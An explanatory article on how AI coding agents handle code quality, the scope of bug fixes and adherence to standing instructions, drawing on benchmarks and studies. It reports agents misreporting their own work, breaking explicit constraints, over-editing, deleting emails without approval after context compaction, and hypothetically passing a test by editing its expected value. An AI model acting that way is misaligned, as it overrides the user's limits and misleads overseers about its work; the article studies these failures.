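Orlanski and colleagues also tested whether asking for better code helps. Their "anti-slop" prompt lists things to avoid, including oversized functions, long chains of conditions and unusual error handlers. A second prompt, "plan-first", tells the agent to plan, write a simple solution, check it and then refactor, which means improving the structure without changing what the program does. They tried both on three OpenAI models. These are the averages for anti-slop:

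| Model | Erosion | Verbosity | Checkpoints fully solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 0.64 → 0.42 | 0.46 → 0.31 | 11.2% → 11.2% |
| GPT 5.4 | 0.51 → 0.28 | 0.33 → 0.24 | 10.7% → 9.2% |
| GPT 5.5 | 0.49 → 0.21 | 0.32 → 0.21 | 14.8% → 9.2% |

According to the paper's summary, explicit guidance lowered initial verbosity and erosion by up to a third but did not slow the decline afterwards. This understates the reduction in erosion, since the average for GPT 5.5 fell by more than half. But the code usually still got worse with each checkpoint. The one exception was GPT 5.4 with the anti-slop prompt, whose code improved between the first checkpoint and the last.

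Starting from a better position helps even if the decline continues at the same speed. Erosion grew by about 2.6 points per checkpoint across all agents, so a drop of 28 points offsets roughly ten checkpoints of growth. No problem in the benchmark has more than eight. The prompt may therefore be most of the remedy for a short project, but on a program that people extend for years, the steady decline would eventually cancel the gain.

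The prompts also raised the cost per checkpoint by 12% on average, and GPT 5.5 fully solved 18 checkpoints with the anti-slop prompt, down from 29. Each model was run only once with each prompt, so some of that difference may be chance.

The wording of the anti-slop prompt may partly explain why the decline continued. From the second checkpoint on, it included the instruction to "focus only on adding in the new features", which discourages the restructuring that would have kept the old functions small. But code also declined under plan-first, which explicitly called for refactoring. General advice seems to affect how an agent writes new code more than whether it revises old code. A specific request, such as "restructure `find_matches` so that a new kind of rule needs no new branch", might work better. The New York University diary is consistent with this, because the agent there built good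 designs once the author had described them.

Test results can help more than advice when the problem is correctness. *StaminaBench* (Sobal, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asked agents with open-weight models to build a web server and then modify it over up to 100 rounds. Without test results, even the best combination of model and harness averaged only about six successful rounds. When agents could see the failed tests and try again, some lasted up to 12 times as long. The tests checked only how the server behaved, so a patch in the wrong place would pass as long as the server gave the right answers.

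### What maintainers reject

Maintainers judge a patch on more than whether the code behaves correctly. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three open-source Python projects to review 296 agent-written patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of those. They didn't know whether any given patch came from a person or an agent.

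METR divides an agent's acceptance rate by the 68% baseline, so an agent with 34% of its patches accepted would have an adjusted rate of 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have turned down about half of the agent patches that passed the tests. They could give three main reasons: the patch did not properly fix the reported problem, it broke other code, or its quality was too low. A symptom patch could fall under any of these, so the study gives no separate rate for symptom patches. Poor quality alone accounted for more of Claude Opus 4's failures than of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

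The agents had one attempt and, unlike a human contributor, could not respond to a review. METR therefore does not treat the result as a limit on what agents can do. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Acceptance rates on GitHub look much better, but a merge often involves no independent judgement. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) reports that projects merged 71% of 33,596 agent pull requests, with rates from 43% for Copilot to 83% for Codex. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 1,105 pull requests in which agents tried to make programs faster. Among the merged ones, the person running the agent opened and merged the request in 81% of cases for Codex, 84% for Claude Code and 95% for Cursor, usually within minutes and without leaving a review.

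Rejections on GitHub are not much more informative, because maintainers in that study mostly gave no reason. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites an earlier analysis in which most rejections came from reviewers abandoning the pull request, duplicate work, and failing builds or tests. None of these shows whether the agent had fixed the cause of a bug.

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, built the benchmark FrontierCode with maintainers of 36 projects. The maintainers helped write 150 tasks and listed in advance the faults that would make them refuse a patch. A solution with any of these faults scores zero. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) reports that the best model in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks. These scores also include points for style, so they are not acceptance rates.

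In one FrontierCode task, the agent must send every warning in a program through a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`. For multi-line warnings, Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line and printed the rest directly to the error output. The user sees the same text either way. But if a developer later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, only the first line will go to the file and the rest will stay on the screen. The patch fails the maintainers' criteria, although no test of the program's current output would catch the problem.

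Newer models still often write code that works but doesn't meet a project's standards. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* reports a basic solve rate and a stricter "tasteful" one, which also takes code quality into account. Opus 5.5 scored 61.8% on the basic measure and 39.3% on the stricter one, and GPT-6 Astra scored 60.0% and 36.8%, so more than a third of each model's working solutions fell short on quality. The judge compares each solution with the existing code and a reference solution, and scores both the quality of the approach and whether the change is minimal. Some of the solutions that fell short may therefore have changed too much rather than too little.

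## How far a fix should reach

The scope of a request is the set of changes it authorises. The user asked for German prices to come out right everywhere, so an agent that patches only the shop's invoices does too little. An agent that repairs the parser but also renames it, reformats the file and adds a currency setting goes beyond the request, which is called over-editing. A single patch can make both mistakes, for instance by reformatting the whole invoice file while leaving refunds wrong.

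The wrong tax rate is a harder case. The user never mentioned it, but the agent has seen the test fail and could correct the rate by changing one line. Programmers have good arguments both for leaving such a bug alone and for fixing it.

### The case for leaving other bugs alone

The argument for small changes has three premises:

1. Every changed line costs someone time to review.
2. Edits that nobody requested carry risk.
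3. The user decides what gets worked on.

The conclusion is that the agent should report other defects and leave them.

OpenAI's *Prompting*, part of the Codex documentation, supports the first premise by recommending smaller tasks, which are easier for the agent to test and for the user to review. If the tax correction arrives in the same patch as the new parser, the owner has to separate the two to accept only one. But this is mainly a reason to keep the changes apart, which the agent could do by putting the tax rate in its own commit. Checking that one line would probably take the owner less time than reading a report about it, asking for the fix and then checking the same line.

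The second premise is true partly because people don't look for damage from an edit they didn't ask for. After this session, the owner will try some German prices but has no reason to check the tax on English invoices. But leaving a bug is also risky, because later work may build on it, as happened in the SWE-Maintain experiments. The premise therefore supports leaving a bug only when repairing it is riskier. Unlike many bugs, the tax rate already has a test that would confirm the repair.

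The owner's priorities may depend on things that the code doesn't reveal. Another developer may already be correcting the tax rate, or the accountant may want to choose the day it changes because invoices sent at 16% will need correcting. The agent therefore has a strong reason to leave a bug whose repair involves such a decision. But many repairs don't involve one, and sometimes the owner has already made it. In the O'Reilly account, the author had said that every known bug should be fixed in the current release, so the agent went against the owner's priorities by leaving bugs.

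None of the three premises supports silence. An owner can't set priorities among bugs they have never heard of.

### The case for fixing what the agent finds

One argument for letting the agent fix the bug is that it has already done the work of understanding it. By the time it sees the tax test fail, it has found its way around the project, run the tests and read the configuration that holds the rate, all of which a later session would have to repeat. But the agent may know only that the program calculates 160 euros where the test expects 190, and not whether a report on orders from 2020 still needs the old rate. If it does understand the bug, it can pass on most of that knowledge by giving the file, the line and the correct value in its report.

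Reports can also be incomplete or forgotten. Xu and colleagues found that agents' reports omit much of what happened in a session, and an owner who reads about the tax test in the morning may forget it by the afternoon. Unrequested edits can also go unnoticed in a long patch, but unlike an unread report, they still change the program. Recording the bug in the project's list of open issues would solve much of the problem without changing the code.

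The third argument is that whoever works on code is responsible for its state. Teams often expect the programmer who maintains a module to keep it working, no matter who introduced a bug, and Vanik's stop hook applies a similar standard to agents by never treating a failure as pre-existing. But a maintainer has the authority to decide how the module should work and gets the complaints when it fails. An agent doesn't have that authority or get the complaints. The person who merges its patch is responsible for it, and can give the agent the authority, for example with a line in the instruction file saying that all tests must pass before the work counts as finished.

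Much of the disagreement depends on whether anyone acts on reports. In a team that reads every closing message and files the bugs, reporting the tax rate instead of fixing it only delays the fix briefly. When the owner only checks that the order test passes, a report achieves nothing and a correct fix is worth more, but that owner is also the least likely to notice an incorrect one.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their agents

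OpenAI explicitly instructs Codex not to fix unrelated bugs, but only for some models. Tech Dev Notes, a site that mirrors the files of Codex's command-line program, reproduces the prompts for two of them, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-Codex. The prompt for GPT-5.1, a model from November 2025, includes the rule "Do not attempt to fix unrelated bugs or broken tests." Under this prompt, the agent isn't responsible for such problems but may mention them in its final message. It should keep changes minimal, work with "surgical precision" in an existing project, and fix root causes where possible. A project's AGENTS.md can override these rules. The prompt for GPT-5-Codex has no rule about unrelated bugs.

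In a new prompt for GPT-5.5, OpenAI tells the agent to keep edits "closely scoped" to what the request implies and to leave unrelated refactors alone unless it needs them to finish safely. The prompt doesn't mention unrelated bugs. Willison (2026) quoted from it on 28 April 2026, and Gizmodo reports in *'Never Talk About Goblins'* that OpenAI itself posted it on GitHub.

OpenAI's current guides leave more of the decision to developers. *Using GPT-6.2* advises them to specify how narrowly the model should scope a change. *Using GPT-6* warns that GPT-6 Astra can be more sensitive than earlier models to instructions in files such as AGENTS.md, and is more likely to ask a question instead of making an assumption. An old instruction to keep changes minimal, left in such a file, may therefore affect a new model more than it affected the model it was written for.

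Anthropic's rules for Claude Code have focused on unnecessary additions. An excerpt published as *Claude Code System Prompt* limits the agent to changes that are "directly requested or clearly necessary" and adds, "A bug fix doesn't need surrounding code cleaned up." A copy of Anthropic's *Anti-Overengineering Prompt* contains almost the same text and describes it as official guidance for Claude Opus 4.5, a November 2025 model. The text warns against extra features, refactoring and handlers for errors that can't happen. Correcting a wrong tax rate is none of these, so the model has to judge whether the correction is "clearly necessary".

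The minimal-change rule may not apply to newer models. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (24 July 2026) reports that the company removed more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. For example, it replaced a strict limit on comments with an instruction to match the surrounding code. The post does not reproduce the whole new prompt, so a reader would need to check that a recent session's prompt still contained the minimal-change rule before blaming the rule for the agent's behaviour.

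Milco's *Proceed Without Asking* quotes another passage, which tells Claude Code to go ahead with reversible actions that follow from the request and to stop only for destructive actions or real changes of scope. Milco got the passage from the agent, so the wording may not be exact. Milco looked for it because the agent kept doing things that nobody had approved, which is the opposite problem from neglect.

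Projects set their own limits. Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, tells agents to make only edits that directly solve the task. A prompt in the repository of the Dart programming language allows "reasonable, directly implied follow-up actions" but requires the agent to confirm before going significantly further.

### How much neglect is obedience

If an agent with the GPT-5.1 prompt sees the tax test fail and reports the failure without fixing it, the agent has followed OpenAI's instructions. An owner who wants the rate fixed can say so in the instruction file. An agent that doesn't report the failure hasn't broken the rule either, because the prompt permits a mention but doesn't require one. OpenAI could make such omissions less common by changing "may" to "must" in the prompt.

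The instructions excuse very little else. None of them allows an agent to hard-code a total or falsely report that all tests pass, and an agent that patches only the invoices disobeys the GPT-5.1 prompt's rule about root causes. OpenAI's *Codex Prompting Guide*, written for GPT-5.3-Codex, is stricter. Its recommended prompt forbids broad error handlers and silent default values, and requires the agent to fix the root cause, not just a symptom. A demand for minimal changes could still lead an agent to patch the symptom when the proper repair is much longer, but in the shop example the two are about the same length.

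Obedience also can't explain why an agent left a bug it never noticed, and Wang and colleagues found that agents usually failed to notice errors left over from an earlier stage. To find out how often obedience is the reason an agent leaves an unrelated bug it has noticed, someone could run the same model on the same tasks with and without the line about unrelated bugs, then count the bugs it fixed and reported. Nobody appears to have published this comparison, but one experiment on over-editing shows that a single sentence in the prompt can have a large effect.

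### When the bug is already fixed

Sometimes an agent should change nothing, because another developer has already fixed the bug and nobody closed the report. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026), Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues built a benchmark, FixedBench, to test whether agents recognise this. They took 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, applied the developers' fix to each project and saved it as the latest commit. Then they gave agents the original bug report. An agent succeeds if it leaves the program's code unchanged, though it may add tests or edit comments and documentation.

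| Model | Harness | Tasks with no code change |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Codex | 68.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 65.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Codex | 60.5% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Sorcar | 57.6% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen Code | 50.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini CLI | 36.5% |

The 68.0% figure comes from Vaughan's *Coding Agents Are “Fixing” Correct Code*, while Gloaguen and colleagues write that no model exceeded 67%. The difference is about two of the 200 tasks. By either figure, even the best agent made unnecessary edits in about a third of its runs. The study predates GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI describes as better at staying within the boundaries of a task, so current models may score higher.

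An earlier project page from ETH Zurich's SRI Lab, where part of the team works, gives much lower figures, about 50% for the best models and less than 30% for most others. These come from a different experiment, which did not include GPT-5.3-Codex and used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 135 from AGENTbench, the lab's collection of newer and less well-known projects.

Harder tasks could easily explain why Sonnet 4.6 scored about 50% on the page and 65% in the paper. They explain GPT-5.4 mini's scores of 24% and 60.5% less convincingly. If the 24% covers all 235 tasks, the model succeeded on about 56. At the paper's rate, it would have succeeded on about 60 of the 100 SWE-bench tasks alone. The change of tasks would not quite account for the gap even if the model had failed every AGENTbench task, so something else in the set-up, such as the prompt or the model's settings, probably changed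 too. The higher figures are not evidence that agents improved between the two experiments.

#### Why reproducing the bug helps

Reproducing a bug means triggering it on purpose. A bug report may be out of date, and following its steps shows whether the bug still exists. In the shop example, the agent could call `parse_price("1.299,00")` before editing anything. If the result is 1299.0, someone has already fixed the parser.

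Gloaguen and colleagues used a judge model to classify what Sonnet 4.6 did in each session. The agent reproduced the bug before making any edit in 49.2% of the runs where it correctly left the code alone and 30.0% of the runs where it changed the code. It looked at the project's history, where the latest commit was the fix, in 63.8% of the first group and 31.4% of the second. These shares are approximate. When the researchers labelled 50 sessions by hand, they agreed with 80.5% of the judge's labels, and the judge had assigned 75.0% of theirs.

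Sonnet 4.6 made unnecessary edits in 35% of its FixedBench runs. In 25.7% of those runs, or about 9% of the total, it had explicitly recognised that the bug was already fixed and changed the code anyway. Of the runs with unnecessary edits, 87.1% included a fix for a similar problem that the bug report didn't describe, and 47.1% included an edit that didn't change what the program did. Some of the similar problems may have been real bugs, but FixedBench counts any change to working code as a failure, so its scoring favours small changes.

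The researchers also varied the instructions. These are the shares of tasks in which the agent correctly left the code alone:

| Instructions | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to address the report | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or report that it is gone | 80.5% | 88.5% |

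Telling Sonnet 4.6 to reproduce the bug and fix it raised the share of runs in which it reproduced the bug first from 42.5% to 70.0%, but its score barely changed. Adding permission to finish without an edit raised the score by 15 points, although the agent recognised the existing fix about equally often with both prompts (79.5% and 81.0%). So reproducing a bug helps an agent see that the work is done, but the agent also needs to know that it may leave the code unchanged. None of the four prompts clearly reduced either model's success on real, unfixed bugs.

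Prompts that push for action need care. The prompt in OpenAI's *Codex Prompting Guide* requires every run to end in "a concrete edit or an explicit blocker plus a targeted question", but an agent that finds the bug already fixed has no edit to make and nothing blocking it. Agents may therefore make some unnecessary edits, as well as leave some bugs unfixed, because they are following instructions.

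Making the fix easier to discover helped less than permission to stop. When the project already contained a test for the repaired bug, Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.7% and GPT-5.4 mini scored 70.0%. Without the project's history or a working environment, Sonnet scored 50.0% and GPT-5.4 mini 52.5% when given only the bug report, but they still scored 72.9% and 85.0% with permission to stop. Raising GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning effort from the lowest level to the highest added about four points, within the margin of error.

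#### When an earlier fix was wrong

Seven, in *Coding Agents Aren’t Broken. The Instructions Are*, argues that people are wrong to blame the models. According to the project page, permission to stop raised GPT-5.4 mini's score from 24% to 77%, so the model had an ability that the instructions hid. The researchers attribute the problem to training that rewards producing a patch. Seven is right that the models could usually tell the bug was gone. But someone has to suspect that the bug report is out of date to give the instruction, and it can do harm if the bug is still there.

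Gloaguen and colleagues tested this on 150 tasks in which a weaker model had already attempted a fix and got it wrong, so the code still needed changing. With only the bug report, Sonnet 4.6 left the code unchanged in 70.7% of the tasks and GPT-5.4 mini in 77.3%. The instruction to reproduce and then fix or report made the problem worse, raising the figures to 81.3% and 93.6%.

Its effect on the number of bugs solved is less certain. Sonnet 4.6's solve rate fell from 8.7% to 6.0% and GPT-5.4 mini's from 5.3% to 2.9%, but differences this small could be chance. The tasks were also hard, and agents solved only about a quarter of them even when they started from code without the wrong patch. Starting with the wrong patch cut that rate by more than two-thirds under the original instructions.

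A likely reason is that agents try the example in the bug report, and an incomplete fix can handle it. Suppose an earlier session had added the inline check to the shop's invoices. A new agent that repeats the reported order gets 2,598.00, reports that the bug is gone and leaves refunds wrong. An instruction to try the other callers before stopping might prevent this, though the researchers did not test one.

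### Fix, report or ask

A simple rule for defects outside the request would be for the agent to fix only those it must fix to complete the request, and report the rest. It should ask before making any repair that would change something other people rely on. Four cases from the shop show how well the rule works.

**A typo nearby.** If an agent is editing `parse_price` and the comment above it contains the word "thousnads", the agent should fix the typo, even though the rule is to report it. The program ignores comments, and the owner would spend longer reading about the typo than reviewing the correction. A misspelt setting is riskier to correct. If the configuration calls the locale `LOCAEL` and three other files use the same spelling, correcting it only in the configuration will break all three.

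**A security hole in another module.** While checking which code calls the parser, the agent notices that customers can read each other's refunds by changing the order number in the web address. The German price fix doesn't depend on repairing this, so under the rule the agent should report it. That is probably right, because a repair requires knowing who should have access, and a wrong guess could lock out the shop's support staff. But the rule treats this report the same as one about a slow test. The agent should put the hole at the top of its message, and it could prepare a repair on a separate branch for the owner to review. It should not describe the hole in a public list of issues, where attackers could read it. The GPT-5.1 prompt would let the agent say nothing, and the published Claude Code excerpt requires an immediate fix only for insecure code that the agent wrote.

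**A failing test that blocks the task.** Suppose the shop accepts a change only when every test passes. The parser is finished, but the failing tax test blocks the change. Under the GPT-5.1 prompt, the agent must persist until the task is completely handled but must not fix broken tests, and here those instructions conflict. Under the rule, the answer depends on what the owner asked for. If the request was to repair the parser, the agent has finished and should report what is blocking the change. If the request was to get the repair accepted tonight, the agent should also correct the tax rate, in a separate commit that the owner can examine or undo on its own. Permission to remove an obstacle is risky, because the agent could also get the test to pass by changing the expected tax from 190 to 160. The rule must therefore require the agent to repair the cause of the failure and leave the test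 alone.

A repair that changes a public interface, the part of a program that outside code relies on, can break that outside code. The repaired `parse_price` still returns a `float`, a type of number that cannot represent most decimal fractions exactly. In Python, `1.10 * 3` gives 3.3000000000000003. Returning a `Decimal`, which stores such prices exactly, would be better for money. But if the accountant's program calls `parse_price` and multiplies the result by `1.19`, it will stop with an error, because Python can't multiply a `Decimal` by a `float`. The agent may not know that this program exists, even if it updates every caller in the shop's code.

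The agent should ask the user here, as the rule requires. OpenAI similarly advises preserving behaviour that callers rely on unless the task requires a change. If the application provides a tool for it, GPT-6.2 can ask the user a question and meanwhile carry on with whatever doesn't depend on the answer. If nobody replies, the agent can keep the `float`, finish the German prices and repeat the question in its closing message.

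## Why standing instructions are broken in long sessions

An agent may leave a bug alone because its instructions tell it to keep changes small, but agents also break their instructions. The shop's instruction file requires locale codes to stay in the configuration, but the agent that patched the invoices wrote `"de_DE"` into `invoices.py`. Suppose it did this late in a long session, after hours of following the rule.

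### Four explanations for one broken rule

The rule may no longer be in the model's context. If the harness compacted the conversation and the summary omitted the rule, the model wrote the patch without it.

Or the rule may still be in the context but have too little influence on the code the model writes. The model has read thousands of lines of code and test output since the session began, and nothing in the current step mentions locale codes.

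A trained default may also override the rule. If code in the model's training data often compares settings with literal values, the model may tend to write `== "de_DE"` regardless of what the instruction file requires.

Finally, two rules may conflict. If the instruction file also forbids edits to `config.py` without approval, the agent cannot add a constant such as `config.GERMAN`, and it may break one rule to obey the other.

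Someone who has the harness's full log and can rerun the session from any point could tell these explanations apart:

| Explanation | What to do | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The rule left the context | Read the text that the harness sent to the model just before the edit | The rule is missing |
| The rule had too little influence | Restate the rule just before the edit and rerun that step | The agent obeys |
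| A trained default overrode the rule | Give the same rule and task in a new, short session | The agent still writes the code inline |
| Two rules conflicted | Remove the other rule and rerun the step | The agent obeys |

A developer should first check the log to see whether the rule was still in the agent's context. Restating the rule and rerunning the task can't show this, because restating it would also help if it had left the context. Each rerun should be repeated several times, since an agent may obey a rule once and break it the next time.

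### What developers objected to in 20,574 sessions

Developers complain to their agents about broken constraints more than any other problem. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions from 1,639 repositories. Of these, 14,789 came from chat histories that developers saved with the tool SpecStory and published on GitHub. The other 5,785 came from SWE-chat, a collection of sessions whose developers agreed to public logging. The sessions date from September 2024 to April 2026. About 60% took place in a code editor and the rest on the command line.

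GPT-5.4 read each session and recorded every episode in which the developer corrected the agent or objected to its work, with quotations as evidence. In a second pass, the model rejected episodes that the quotations did not support, leaving 16,118 of the original 29,896. In many of the rejected episodes, it had recorded that the agent had not done something, though the agent might have done it outside the log. Two experts checked 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% of them genuine. Annotators also rated how completely the method had found the episodes in 30 sessions, giving an average score of 1.77 out of 2.

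The model then labelled the episodes, sometimes with more than one problem each:

| Problem | All | Editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit constraint | 38.33% | 32.26% | 49.49% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 26.95% | 28.39% | 24.31% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.58% | 20.36% | 26.66% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.82% | 22.89% | 8.49% |
| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.56% | 12.78% | 9.30% |
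| Went beyond the request | 10.20% | 11.50% | 7.80% |
| Ran a faulty command | 2.87% | 2.09% | 4.32% |

The constraints include one-off requests as well as standing rules. For example, one developer wanted a minimal database change to let one column be empty, and the agent expanded it into a full migration. In a case of misreporting, a developer asked whether a task was completely finished, and the agent replied that all ten parts were done. The developer then got an error because a database column was missing. In 27.56% of the misreporting episodes, the agent had also broken a constraint.

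These percentages are shares of complaints, so they do not mean that agents broke 38% of their instructions. They can also give the wrong impression of command-line agents, which had fewer episodes per user message (0.051) than editor agents (0.132). Multiplying these rates by the shares in the table gives roughly 4.3 broken constraints per 100 messages in editors and 2.5 at the command line. Developers tend to hand over larger jobs at the command line, so the gap may be even wider for the same amount of work.

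Episodes per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, while broken constraints and misreporting each made up a growing share of them. Agents could have broken rules less often even as the share of broken constraints grew. For example, if episodes fell from 10 to 6 per 100 messages and the share of broken constraints rose from 30% to 45%, broken constraints would fall from 3 to 2.7 per 100 messages.

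Part of the overall fall may come from the growing number of command-line sessions, which had fewer episodes per message. The share of broken constraints rose in both kinds of session. The rise in misreporting is less certain because it was not statistically significant in either kind alone.

### How often forgetting is the cause

Tang and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 label the cause of each episode:

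| Cause | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Did not follow an instruction it had clearly received | 36.49% |
| Unclear from the log | 26.85% |
| Ambiguous or incomplete request | 15.36% |
| Acted before gathering enough information | 11.11% |
| Expanded the scope of the request | 9.47% |
| Lost earlier context | 4.30% |
| A default overrode an explicit constraint | 2.44% |

Failure to follow a received instruction accounts for 73.68% of the episodes with a broken constraint. It is more than eight times as common as lost context, which suggests that forgetting is not the main reason agents break rules.

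However, this label is a residual category, used when the agent clearly received an instruction, did not follow it, and no more specific cause fits. In the shop, it could cover a rule with too little influence, but also a trained default that left no trace in the conversation, so the 2.44% for defaults may be too low. Conflicting instructions were so rare (0.11%) that the researchers merged them with ambiguous requests. But their logs contain prompts, replies and tool calls, so a conflict with the harness's system prompt could easily go unnoticed.

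The two human annotators agreed less often on causes than on any of the other five types of label. They chose the same causes for 65% of a sample of 100 episodes, and GPT-5.4 matched their final labels 72% of the time. The log shows that the developer stated a rule, but not whether the rule was still in the context window an hour later.

Most of the sessions were also short. The median session had three user messages in editors and five at the command line, although one message can set off many tool calls. Forgetting may be rare overall but common in the few sessions long enough for the harness to compact them.

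The study also leaves out every shortcut that the developer did not notice or corrected without comment. If the shop's owner never opens `invoices.py`, they won't complain about the inline locale code, and the study won't record an episode. The same applies to a false report that nobody checks.

### Rules that compaction removes

Compaction removes some kinds of rules much more often than others. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) studied 44 sessions from SWE-chat in which the harness had compacted the conversation at least once. They extracted 269 constraints that users had stated before compaction and had a model check whether the next summary contained them. The summaries dropped about 19% overall. They dropped 6.2% of the requirements for what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of those about what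 to leave alone. A second model judged the overall loss to be 24.5%.

Product requirements are also easier to recover, because the agent can often infer them from the files it has already written, while an instruction such as "don't touch the tax code" may exist only in the conversation. By this reasoning, the locale rule is relatively safe, because the harness or the agent can reread the file it is in. A rule the owner typed into the chat that morning is at greater risk.

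Repeated compaction makes the loss worse. In another experiment, Salle and colleagues asked agents to rebuild existing programs under three rules: no copying, no internet access, and an original implementation. The first summary omitted an average of 0.92 rules and the tenth omitted 1.93, even though the summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51 rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73. But agents started cheating before the first compaction, so missing rules don't explain why they started.

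*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) gives an example where the loss does lead to a violation. A user asks for suggestions about which emails to delete and tells the agent not to act until told to. The agent complies at first. The summary then leaves out this condition and describes the task as deleting promotional and spam emails. When the user asks the agent to continue, it deletes ten emails without approval.

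A harness can also lose other material, as when a bug in Claude Code discarded the model's earlier reasoning.

### Rules that agents break while they still have them

Commits provide evidence that does not depend on complaints. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, compared 2,053 rules from instruction files with the commits that agents made while those rules were in force. They generated a small script for each rule and ran it on every commit that touched a relevant type of file. On average, agents followed a rule in 59.8% of these commits, but few rules were anywhere near that average:

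- 54.4% of the rules held in every commit.
- 37.3% held in none.
- 8.3% held in some commits and not in others.

Most rules were followed either in all of their relevant commits or in none. If agents mostly forgot rules partway through their work, many more rules would be followed in some commits and broken in others. This suggests that the rule itself matters more than forgetting, for example because it matches or contradicts what the agent would do anyway. But half the rules had at most three relevant commits, and about a quarter had only one, where compliance can only be 0% or 100%. Among rules with at least five relevant commits, 86.2% were still followed in all of them or none.

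The scripts could also produce this pattern by mistake. In a manual check of 94 scripts, only 71.3% tested their rule correctly. A common error was to treat an example in the instruction file as a literal requirement, which made the script too strict. The scripts also checked whole files instead of only the changed lines, so an old violation could make every later commit fail. And a rule that agents always followed may just describe what they do without being told.

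McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, tested a rule that no agent would follow by chance. The instruction file told Claude Code to begin every new or modified function with the comment `// @tracked`. Without the rule, the comment never appeared. Across 1,650 sessions, McMillan checked 16,050 functions in the order the agent wrote them.

The odds that a function had the comment fell by an average of 5.6% with each function the agent wrote. A 75% chance for the first function, for instance, would fall to about 63% by the eleventh. The decline was steep when the agent built a dashboard, milder when it reorganised a sidebar, and absent on average when it added a login system. In sessions where the agent omitted the comment, it typically first did so at the fourth function, and it still added the comment to 55% of the functions after that.

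In the dashboard task, functions in component files had the required comment 98% of the time when they were among the first three functions, but only 14% of the time from the sixteenth function on. In page and layout files, the comment stayed common throughout. This decline is hard to explain by the rule having left the context, because an agent that no longer had the rule would presumably have omitted the comment everywhere. The sessions were also fairly short, with a median of 14 agent turns. McMillan noticed the decline only while analysing the data, so it needs a separate test. An agent might also treat a more useful rule differently.

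The same experiment found little sign that conflict between files caused agents to break the instruction. When a second file forbade comments inside functions, 64.1% of functions had the required comment, compared with 63.7% when it did not. The length of the instruction file, from 25 to 500 lines, made no detectable difference either. The task mattered much more, with the comment present in 71.3% of functions for the dashboard and 45.1% for the sidebar.

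### Experiments that vary the length of a conversation

McMillan's later functions differ from the earlier ones in content as well as position. An experiment on length should keep the rule and the kind of request the same and vary only the amount of conversation before the request.

*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this, though it tested general chat, not programming. The researchers gave 11 models, ten of them open-weight, a rule about style or format in the first message, followed by 50 everyday questions from a simulated user. With a single, unchanging rule, average compliance fell by 26% between the first reply and the last. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost at most 12%. When a conversation outgrew a model's context window, the researchers dropped the oldest messages, which in some cases may have removed the rule itself.

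When researchers replaced the rule with a new one every five or ten turns, compliance returned each time to about its initial level, even late in the conversation. How far back the rule was given therefore seems to matter more than the conversation's total length, although compliance fell faster after each replacement than it had at the start.

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) shows that models can start to break prohibitions as a session goes on while still following requirements. The models investigated a simulated server fault under eight formatting rules, and Gamage tested their replies at points between turn 5 and turn 25. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73% of replies at turn 5 but only 33% at turn 16, though it included a required incident number every time. Two other models showed a similar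 difference, while Gemma 4 31B obeyed almost all the rules throughout.

These figures come from a version of the test that added 20 extra tool descriptions, about 10,000 tokens, to the context. In a wider analysis, the amount of text predicted failures, but the number of turns did not. The model may also have kept including the required items because it could copy them from its earlier replies, whereas a reply without bullet points gives it nothing to copy. If so, a coding agent might follow "take locale codes from `config.LOCALE`" for longer than "never write locale codes in the program", though nobody has tested this.

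None of these experiments varies only the length of a coding session. An evaluator could do this in the shop by asking for the German price fix immediately, after 20 unrelated requests, and after 100. Each time, they would check the log to confirm that the rule was still in the context, then count the inline locale codes.

### What "constraint decay" measures

The title of Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026), in *Constraint decay*, suggests that rules wear off over time, but the study varies the number of rules and not the length of the session. Agents had to build the server side of a website for publishing articles, with 19 operations such as creating an article or a comment. The required behaviour was the same in all 80 tasks. Each task named one of eight web frameworks, and up to three further constraints applied:

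- The code must have four separate layers, with fixed rules about which layer may use which.
- It must store its data in a particular database, either PostgreSQL or SQLite.
- It must access the database through a particular library.

The agent received all the rules for its task at the start. Tests made 32 requests to the finished program and checked 291 details of the replies. The table shows the average share of these checks that passed for three combinations of harness and model:

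| Harness and model | No further constraints | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, MiniMax-M2.5 | 95.6% | 97.0% | 87.3% | 78.6% |
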